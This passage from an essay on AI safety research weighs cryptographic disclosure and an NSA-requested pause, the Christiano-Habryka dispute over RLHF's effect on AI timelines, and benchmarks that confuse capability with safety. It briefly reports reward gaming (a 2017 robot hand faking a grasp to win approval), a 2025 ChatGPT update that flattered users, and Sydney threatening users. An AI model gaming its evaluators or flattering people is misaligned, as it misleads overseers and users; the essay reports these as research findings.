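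Interpretability research has been slow to produce the insights that Soares expected to be dangerous. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to more practical goals. That makes a sudden discovery about how to build better AI less likely, although practical tools can also help a company improve its products.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

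Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to find better attacks on two algorithms, a proposed method for digital signatures and a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better. Organisations were starting to replace older algorithms with "post-quantum" ones, designed to withstand quantum computers. If AI could break some of the new algorithms, it was better to find out before everyone depended on them.

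More serious findings followed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. They did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

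The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses existed and what to do about them, but did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards so that the models would not help people develop new attacks.

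On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the US government's systems, had advised everyone responsible for national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. New algorithms protect only what people send from now on. If somebody published a practical attack, anyone who had stored older messages could start reading them, and no later update could prevent it.

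The NSA also reportedly asked the companies to stop looking for more weaknesses. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been talking since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not tell whether every company had agreed to pause.

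The next day, Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). One of them said that Anthropic had paused in October. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and to demand a first look at significant findings, but Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

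A pause is a much stronger measure than withholding a result. When researchers withhold a result, they and the people they trust can still learn from it, but during a pause nobody in the laboratory learns anything new. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts withholding results but opposes a pause. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, says that people who discover a threat to systems in use should disclose it responsibly, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she thinks slowing the research itself would be a mistake, because cryptographers come to trust an algorithm only after many people have tried to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

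The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a financial interest in the subject. The argument does not depend on that interest, and others without such a product to sell agree with it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement and said finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

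The best argument for a pause is that each new attack method could be stolen. VandeHei points out that AI companies are responsible for their own security. If they doubt they can keep a method secret, it may be safer to delay discovering it until more systems have moved to the new algorithms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research was done and who saw the results.

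A pause also gives rivals time to catch up. One of Reuters' sources said that it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the estimates concern AI models in general, and a Chinese laboratory might take much more or less than 90 days to find these particular weaknesses, or might already know about them.

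Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the danger is. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum algorithms. Goldwasser could therefore explain that the new attack would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer and did not weaken systems that use unstructured lattices. Only a small group can assess the secret findings this way, so most people have to trust the companies and the government. Under rules the NSA was considering, cryptographers who are not American might even be unable to read their own work if it were classified, one source told Reuters.

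### One set of criteria for three cases

Shevlane and Dafoe designed their criteria for research that people might deliberately misuse, but with small changes the criteria also work for research that might speed up AI development too much.

| | GPT-2 | Interpretability findings | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else would find the result? | Five groups copied it within about six months | Often unclear; older research pointed to the same weakness in state space models | Two companies found weaknesses separately, and foreign laboratories may be months behind |
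| Who could use it to do harm? | Spammers and propagandists, once they had the weights | AI companies with skilled engineers | Probably states and other groups with large amounts of computing power |
| How fast does a fix spread? | Slowly; detection gets harder as models improve | No simple fix; safety research has to keep up | New algorithms exist, but adopting them takes months or years and does not protect old messages |

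OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was reasonable in February 2019, when nobody knew how people would use the model and a delay would do little harm. The case for caution was weaker by August, because several other groups had the full model and OpenAI had found no misuse of the smaller versions. Waiting longer could not have produced a complete defence, because people's habit of trusting fluent writing cannot be fixed like a software flaw. The delay was most useful for giving researchers time to study how to detect generated text and for trying out a procedure that developers could use with more dangerous models.

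Interpretability researchers should normally publish their work, because secrecy would keep it from many of the people who could use it to make AI safer. Most papers will add little to what companies can do, since companies can already improve their models in many other ways. If a finding pointed directly to a much more capable design, it would be sensible to show it to a few trusted colleagues first. Researchers will sometimes fail to recognise such a finding, as could easily have happened with induction heads.

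The case for withholding is strongest in cryptography, because a published method could do great harm and defenders already have a remedy but need time to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their deadline for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. Each month of secrecy protects more systems, provided that no one else finds the weaknesses first. Research can continue in the meantime, and pausing it could leave defenders unaware of further weaknesses that a laboratory in another country might find. Once most systems have switched, publishing the methods will put few new messages at risk, but the companies will still have to consider people whose older messages someone has stored.

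## RLHF: estimating whether a safety technique sped up AI too much

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. The technique made language models better behaved and also much easier to sell, so people in AI safety have argued about whether it did more harm than good. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work at OpenAI, published a defence of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with safety researchers, disagreed in the comments. The two put numbers, in dollars and in weeks, on the harm RLHF may have done, which researchers seldom do for their work.

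### How RLHF works

A new language model has only learned to predict the next word. If someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

They first had contractors write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is also the main alternative to RLHF.

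Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance that a person prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' scores to predict how likely each is to win.

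Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tried to increase was roughly:

r − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model ÷ its probability under the supervised model)

The second term penalizes the language model for moving too far from the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the language model can drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers also mixed some next-word prediction into the training, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at tasks such as translation.

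### Why safety researchers built it

Reinforcement learning normally needs a formula that measures how well a system is doing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the company's safety team wanted to avoid such formulas because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind (2017), whose safety researchers also worked on the project, gave the same reason.

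A backflip, for example, is easy to recognise but hard to define. The OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a formula for one, and the simulated robot they trained with it flipped rather clumsily. A robot did better after a person spent less than an hour comparing about 900 pairs of video clips and choosing the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the same method on other simulated robots and on Atari games. The systems learned most of the tasks with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, people had already trained machines from human ratings for years, but on much simpler problems. The paper's main contribution was to reduce the human time required enough to make the method practical for modern systems.

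The experiments also exposed a weakness. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects won the evaluators' approval by putting its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by drawing lines in the picture to help people judge depth, but a reward based on human approval will always favour whatever looks good to the person judging.

Christiano expected problems of this kind and wanted more people to work on them. He hoped people could eventually supervise very capable systems with help from other AI systems. But in 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it. He expected a working version to change that. In 2018, another OpenAI researcher, Geoffrey Irving, started a larger team to apply RLHF to language models.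 The team finished its first project in 2019.

InstructGPT grew out of this work, and its results were good for both safety and business. When an answer was supposed to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Contractors also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

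Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at the time, spending more on aligning existing models would help OpenAI's customers more than spending the same amount on training larger ones. They presented this as good news for safety, since companies are more likely to adopt a cheap technique. But it also meant that safety researchers had found an inexpensive way to improve the product, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

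### Christiano's defence

Christiano argued that researchers need basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. If nobody has tried RLHF, it is hard to persuade anyone to work on the ways it might fail in future, or to find out which of those failures are real. Researchers can theorize about what will go wrong, but they learn more by building a system and studying it.

Two later proposals, debate and recursive reward modelling, also involve learning a reward from expensive human judgements, so anyone who tries them has to solve many of the engineering problems of RLHF first. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.

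As for the harm, Christiano thought RLHF made little difference to companies' profits at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the most obvious faults. He expected RLHF to become more valuable as models improved, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. More generally, he expected safety researchers to add only a little to progress in capabilities, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to advance it.

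He did not think that all work on RLHF was good for safety, and wanted researchers to justify each project by the failures it addressed. The objection to his own work that he found most convincing was that most of the research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well on models the size of GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the technique and worked on something else. He had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need.

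This admission weakens his first two arguments more than he suggests. Building the basic version early is most useful if researchers can soon move on to the next one.

### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Habryka thought that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. GPT-3 had been available since 2020 without becoming a mass-market product, and in Habryka's view RLHF was almost the only important difference between it and ChatGPT. No other laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

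Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than GPT-3, was designed for conversation with the public instead of for software developers, and was easy to try. He argued that people were astonished partly because they had not noticed how much language models had improved, and that they would soon have found out anyway.

He also thought $10 billion was far too much to credit to one product. If GPT-3, better chips, OpenAI's existence and Google's decisions each got a share that large, the shares would add up to more than the whole. Habryka then explained how the figure fitted into a larger total:

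- Total investment in AI in 2023, including spending inside large companies, was about $200 to 500 billion.
- It might vary by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation depended on how well products did, which gave $50 to 125 billion.
- ChatGPT's $10 billion was therefore 8 to 20% of the variation due to products, and 2 to 5% of total investment.

Much of the disagreement turned out to be about definitions. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting investment, and said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5%. He also withdrew part of his objection about shares, because independent causes partly cancel out. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion typically change the total by about $100 billion, not $1,000 billion.

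All the inputs are guesses, including the total, which another reader thought was much too high. Soon afterwards, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and Habryka raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

### From dollars to weeks

To judge the harm, researchers needed to know how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive because of RLHF. As a first estimate, a 2 to 5% rise in one year's investment adds roughly one to two and a half weeks of ordinary spending. The real speedup should be smaller, because some research takes time regardless of funding, and companies may bid up the price of the same chips and engineers.

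Christiano's figures are similar. He guessed that a 2 to 5% increase would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most things people can) one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because the money that followed ChatGPT was more dangerous than average. Much AI investment pays for ordinary applications, while companies such as OpenAI and Google spend theirs on more general systems. Habryka guessed that each dollar that followed ChatGPT counted three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying the simple estimate by three to five gives about 3 to 13 weeks, and Habryka added some time for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies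 much worse.

Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress over those years by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his estimate that he had brought powerful AI a few days closer. He guessed that this put him among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten.

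| Who estimated it | What the estimate covers | Time by which AI arrives sooner | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | Others would have done the same work fairly soon |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | The public would soon have noticed AI's progress anyway |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | Money that followed ChatGPT counts three to five times as much |

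Both figures are for ChatGPT's whole impact, so estimating RLHF's effect means working out its share. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which gives at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no percentage, but he thought supervised training would have done about as well. If that means RLHF's share was 10%, his one to four weeks become about one to three days. With that assumed share, the two estimates differ by a factor of at least ten for RLHF, compared with only a few times for ChatGPT.

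### Whether supervised training would have done as well

The best direct evidence is an experiment in which Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had gone through only the supervised step. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a history of safety research by someone who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, criticises Christiano using a more dramatic result, in which the small model beat one over a hundred times larger. Ngo describes the larger model as having had supervised training, but it was ordinary GPT-3. The 73% figure is therefore the relevant one, and it shows a clear but not overwhelming advantage for RLHF.

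Another comparison came from OpenAI, which in 2022 released two versions of GPT-3.5 to developers, one trained with RLHF and one without. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. However, the version without RLHF had apparently learned by imitating answers that people had rated highly, so it still depended on human feedback and differed only in the last step of training.

Comparing average quality may also be a mistake, because a company that releases a chatbot to millions of people worries most about its worst answers, and RLHF may help more with those. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened and insulted users. Habryka and Ngo treat it as an example of what happens without RLHF. But Habryka relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Others replied that Sydney had faults, such as constant repetition, that even older models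 without RLHF did not have. Careless training could explain much of its behaviour.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since supported Habryka's side. He had expected RLHF to fail on DeepMind's own chatbot, Sparrow, because it seemed too easy. Ngo reports that Hassabis later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His earlier scepticism makes this a stronger statement, but DeepMind did not test it by launching a product without RLHF.

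On this evidence, supervised training could probably have produced a popular chatbot, but a less reliable one that companies would have hesitated to promote. RLHF's share of the credit looks higher than 10%, but it may be less than half, because ChatGPT also needed a better model, a convenient website and good timing.

### If others would have done it anyway

One reader argued that Christiano's defence undermined itself. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, good or bad. If they would not have, he was responsible for everything it did to speed up AI. Christiano answered that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to get something done sooner or in a different way, and that by the reader's logic, nobody who trained larger language models had made any difference either.

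He is right about this, but the time gained has to be counted for commercial effects as well as for safety. A researcher can't take credit for giving safety a three-year start while dismissing the commercial effects as inevitable. One of Ngo's readers called this sort of reasoning "a kind of accounting fraud".

Christiano's argument can still hold despite this objection if the safety benefits and the commercial effects came at different times. RLHF had little commercial value in 2017 because language models were not yet good enough to sell. If a company with no interest in safety would have developed it in 2022, when it became profitable, then safety researchers gained five years to study it and ChatGPT arrived no earlier than it otherwise would have. If that company would have taken until 2024, ChatGPT might have come up to two years early. The harm therefore depends on how quickly someone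 else would have developed RLHF once it was profitable.

Christiano expected a quick reaction and pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the project if somebody had argued that it would speed up AI. The same problem arises with Sparrow, which Irving led after moving from OpenAI, and with similar work by former OpenAI researchers at Anthropic.

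Ngo notes that the people who would supposedly have built a chatbot anyway were mostly other safety researchers, who justified their own work in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers in this situation to ask what they would want the whole field to do. The long history of learning from human ratings suggests that outsiders would have arrived at RLHF eventually, though given Hassabis's doubts, it might have taken them longer than Christiano assumed.

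### Whether an early alarm helps

Even if RLHF brought powerful AI closer, Christiano was not sure that this was bad. He thought that if companies had avoided RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realized what the models could do. He called this an overhang. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones, and he thought it was better to reach that point with companies already spending heavily, so that they had less room to speed up suddenly. He thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of a delay.

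Governments did pay more attention after ChatGPT. In a conversation published by Anthropic, one of its founders recalled visiting the White House in 2023 and hearing officials say, in effect, that they were watching AI companies closely. The founders agreed that they would never have expected this in 2018. But Habryka feared that regulation would be harder once both Microsoft and Google had committed to AI. Another reader thought that large companies might welcome rules that burdened smaller rivals, and that a frightened public would demand them.

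Ngo objects that people have used the overhang argument to defend speeding up almost everything, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. Progress slows later only if something scarce remains to limit it, and each of these people assumes that limit will be something other than what they work on. Many assumed it would be the supply of computer chips. But investment in chips and data centres has grown enormously, and some safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone, in which case the supply of chips would not slow it much.

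The argument is somewhat persuasive about public awareness, because people were bound to realize what AI can do at some point. Christiano thought they would have realized it by the release of GPT-4, which came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On that assumption, the investment boom started at most about 15 weeks early, and AI progress sped up by less than that, because much of the research was already under way. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so this calculation puts an upper limit on the effect of releasing ChatGPT early and is little help in estimating what would have happened without RLHF.

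Ngo's more general complaint is that researchers can nearly always find a scenario in which their own work did no harm. He is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and doubts that anybody can calculate such effects reliably, particularly when their salary and reputation depend on the answer. He gives Christiano some credit for publishing a retrospective, but thinks it reads as a defence rather than a neutral assessment. He suggests that researchers state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say publicly when one turns out to be false. Christiano's expectation about debate would have been a good candidate, since anyone could have checked it within a few years.

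### What became of RLHF

As RLHF became a normal part of building chatbots, its limits became familiar. OpenAI (2022) warned at ChatGPT's launch that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, partly because nothing in the reinforcement learning step checked whether an answer was true. The model was also long-winded, because the people comparing answers tended to prefer longer ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. The model had learned to produce what people approved of, as the robot hand had in 2017, and OpenAI later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

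Researchers have also found simpler ways to learn from preferences. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several that need no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation doesn't need pairs, only a label for each answer, good or bad. With these methods, companies can do without the reinforcement learning in RLHF. But the methods still use human judgements, and direct preference optimisation relies on the same formula as RLHF for turning scores into probabilities, so they are not evidence that the original research was unnecessary.

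In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model replaces many of the human judgements by comparing answers using a written list of principles. This is cheaper than hiring people, and in a sense it is what Christiano had hoped for, since AI systems help with the supervision. But Ngo argues that researchers never really developed the methods meant to follow RLHF, which would let people reliably check the work of more capable systems. He also expects further work of this kind to mostly help companies train current models on tasks that are hard to grade. Anthropic still has a team working on such methods, and the team's leader replied to Ngo, disagreeing strongly with much of his view of how science progresses.

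Since late 2024, companies have also used reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning, often by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay written about three months after OpenAI announced its first such model, o1, treats this as a separate and more worrying development. Its author did not object to RLHF as long as it did not greatly increase capabilities. It would be unfair to attribute everything that reasoning models can do to RLHF, because reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF and the reward no longer comes from human preferences.

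So Christiano underestimated how much companies would come to depend on RLHF, and the safety research it was supposed to lead to has been slower than he hoped. This makes the balance of RLHF's benefits and harms look worse than it did to him in 2023. Habryka's estimate that RLHF sped up AI by at least four to eight weeks is plausible but near the top of the range that the evidence supports, because it assumes that RLHF deserves at least half the credit for ChatGPT and that nobody else would have supplied it soon.

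### Making models larger for the sake of safety

RLHF also gave OpenAI's safety researchers a reason to build larger models. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, said in a conversation published by Anthropic that early language models "weren't smart enough" for RLHF, and that this was the whole reason for scaling them up. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He went on to lead the work on GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

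In January 2020 several members of the safety team also published "scaling laws", which relate a model's error in predicting text to the model's size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. Each tenfold increase in one of these reduces the error by a roughly constant proportion, as long as the other two don't limit performance. Another of Anthropic's founders said the team had wanted to forecast AI's progress so that people would take both the team and safety seriously.

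Forecasts of this kind help governments and safety researchers know what is coming, but they are just as useful to a company deciding whether to spend a hundred million dollars on a larger model. Ngo says the paper did a lot to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. Irving brought the case for larger language models to DeepMind in 2019 and began work on the company's first one the next year.

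In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said that the group who left OpenAI to found Anthropic believed that models would keep improving with more computation and that scale alone would not give them the right values. Those beliefs are a reason to work on safety early, but not necessarily to make the models larger. According to Ngo, Christiano opposed the push for scale inside OpenAI, while Irving supported it.

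Scaling probably did more than RLHF to speed up AI. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had affected investment more than ChatGPT did, and Christiano thought that the strongest case against safety researchers at OpenAI was their part in training language models, not RLHF. The usual defence is again that somebody else would have trained a model like GPT-3 eventually, because Google had invented the transformer, the design these models are based on, and computation was getting cheaper. But Google's leaders made large language models a top priority only after ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI made such a model arrive more than a few weeks sooner. If researchers scaled up the models mainly to use RLHF on them, the estimate for RLHF should include some of that time.

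## Safetywashing: testing whether a safety result is more than a gain in capabilities

Christiano and Habryka had to guess at RLHF's side effects years after its invention. Researchers can identify some of a new method's side effects much sooner if they measure how it changes a model's general capabilities before they publish it. Without such measurements, ordinary gains in capabilities are easy to present as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing". For example, a company could announce that its new, larger model is more truthful when the model only knows more facts.

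### Two measurements and fifteen questions

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety goal, such as detecting anomalies. They also asked researchers to measure its effect on something that correlates with general capabilities, such as Atari game scores or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

Suppose an ordinary model detects 70% of anomalies and classifies 80% of images correctly. One new method raises detection to 80% without changing accuracy, which is a clear gain in safety. Another also raises detection to 80% but lifts accuracy to 90%. To judge the second method, its inventors would have to measure how well ordinary models with 90% accuracy detect anomalies. If those models also detect 80%, the method improves safety no more than an ordinary gain in accuracy would.

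Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed an "X-Risk Sheet", a questionnaire for people writing safety papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) It has 15 questions. The main ones about long-term effects are, in substance:

- How should the work reduce existential risk, and which dangers does it address directly?
- Which wider conditions does it improve, such as safety culture or the cost of safety features?
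- In what future situation could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life?
- Do the results rest on strong assumptions, or come only from models and tasks well behind the leading ones?
- Would developers have to give up much performance or profit to use it?

The main questions about the balance between safety and capabilities are:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves capabilities?
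- How could it speed up capabilities or bring the danger closer?
- Does it help with goals that capabilities researchers already pursue, such as reasoning, efficiency or helpfulness?
- Are people with more general ability or education usually better at the same skill?
- Does safety improve only as a by-product of better capabilities?

These questions are much more specific than the one NeurIPS asked authors in 2020, and some have yes-or-no answers that a critic can check. The InstructGPT team would have had to answer yes to the question about helpfulness. But filling in the sheet would not have shown them whether RLHF would speed up AI by a day or by two months. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer settles whether a project reduces risk. Authors also still fill in the sheet about their own work.

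### How the capabilities correlation works

A researcher can make both measurements honestly and still choose a poor measure of safety. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, researchers can raise them just by training a bigger model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, examined which benchmarks have this problem.

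The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capabilities, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They standardised the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a score of 1 always means one standard deviation above average, however hard the test is. They then combined each model's 12 standardised scores, z, into one number:

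capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights, w, come from principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, with a limit on the weights' overall size. The result is called the "first principal component". Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so one number per model accounts for about 71% of the variation in all the scores. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

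Finally, the team ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models, ranked from 1 (least capable) to 5 (most capable), and two safety benchmarks:

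| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Sum of d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Safety rank, first benchmark | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | |
| d² | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety rank, second benchmark | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | |
| d² | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 26 |

For the first benchmark, ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9, so its ranking is almost the same as the ranking by capabilities. For the second, ρ = 1 − 156 ÷ 120 = −0.3, so the more capable models tend to be slightly less safe. With only five models, though, −0.3 means very little, because 82 of the 120 possible rankings give a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction.

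Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%, and they count anything under 40% as low. They note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capabilities is in that range ranks models much as another capabilities test would.

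### Which benchmarks followed capabilities in 2024

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to follow capabilities closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a model needs to do to score well | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
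| MT-Bench | Give the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resist prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

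QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The figure for MT-Bench fits the history of RLHF. People prefer answers from smarter models, so a company could report better "alignment" just by making its model larger. Ren and colleagues also scrutinized their own work, since one of them, Hendrycks, had helped create ETHICS.

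These findings describe the models of 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues think some older robustness tests measured something separate from capabilities in earlier models but no longer do.

The results were hard to guess in advance. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that fool image classifiers, and another test uses images whose pixels have been slightly altered to fool them. Both are supposed to measure robustness, and the usual arguments for studying robustness apply equally to both. But among image models, scores on ImageNet-A had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while scores on the altered images had a correlation of −41.8%. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure correlations instead of arguing about them, and call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research.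 That goes too far, because measuring correlations doesn't show which properties are worth testing. Ren and colleagues concede that speculation is useful for identifying ways AI could fail.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended as a clear safety goal, has two common measures. One is calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The other is the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions works out as:

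Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Lower is better on both. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, because the second term is lower for the more accurate model. Among chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and only 20.1% with calibration error.

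Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens, but do not measure how common each is. People tend to accept a paper as safety research because a well-known safety team wrote it. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching. Researchers describe their work as safety research to win grants. Safetywashing may happen even when a benchmark comes with clear instructions. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes one set of questions only for comparison with the real test. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on that set as a measure of safety, although scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities.

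### Knowing the rules and following them

A model needs only knowledge to do well on ETHICS, while the sycophancy test depends on how the model behaves. Ren and colleagues suggested that this might explain why ETHICS scores rise with capabilities and sycophancy scores do not, but warned against relying on the distinction without measuring. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* around this distinction, to test what a model would do if it had a dangerous capability, whether or not it has one now.

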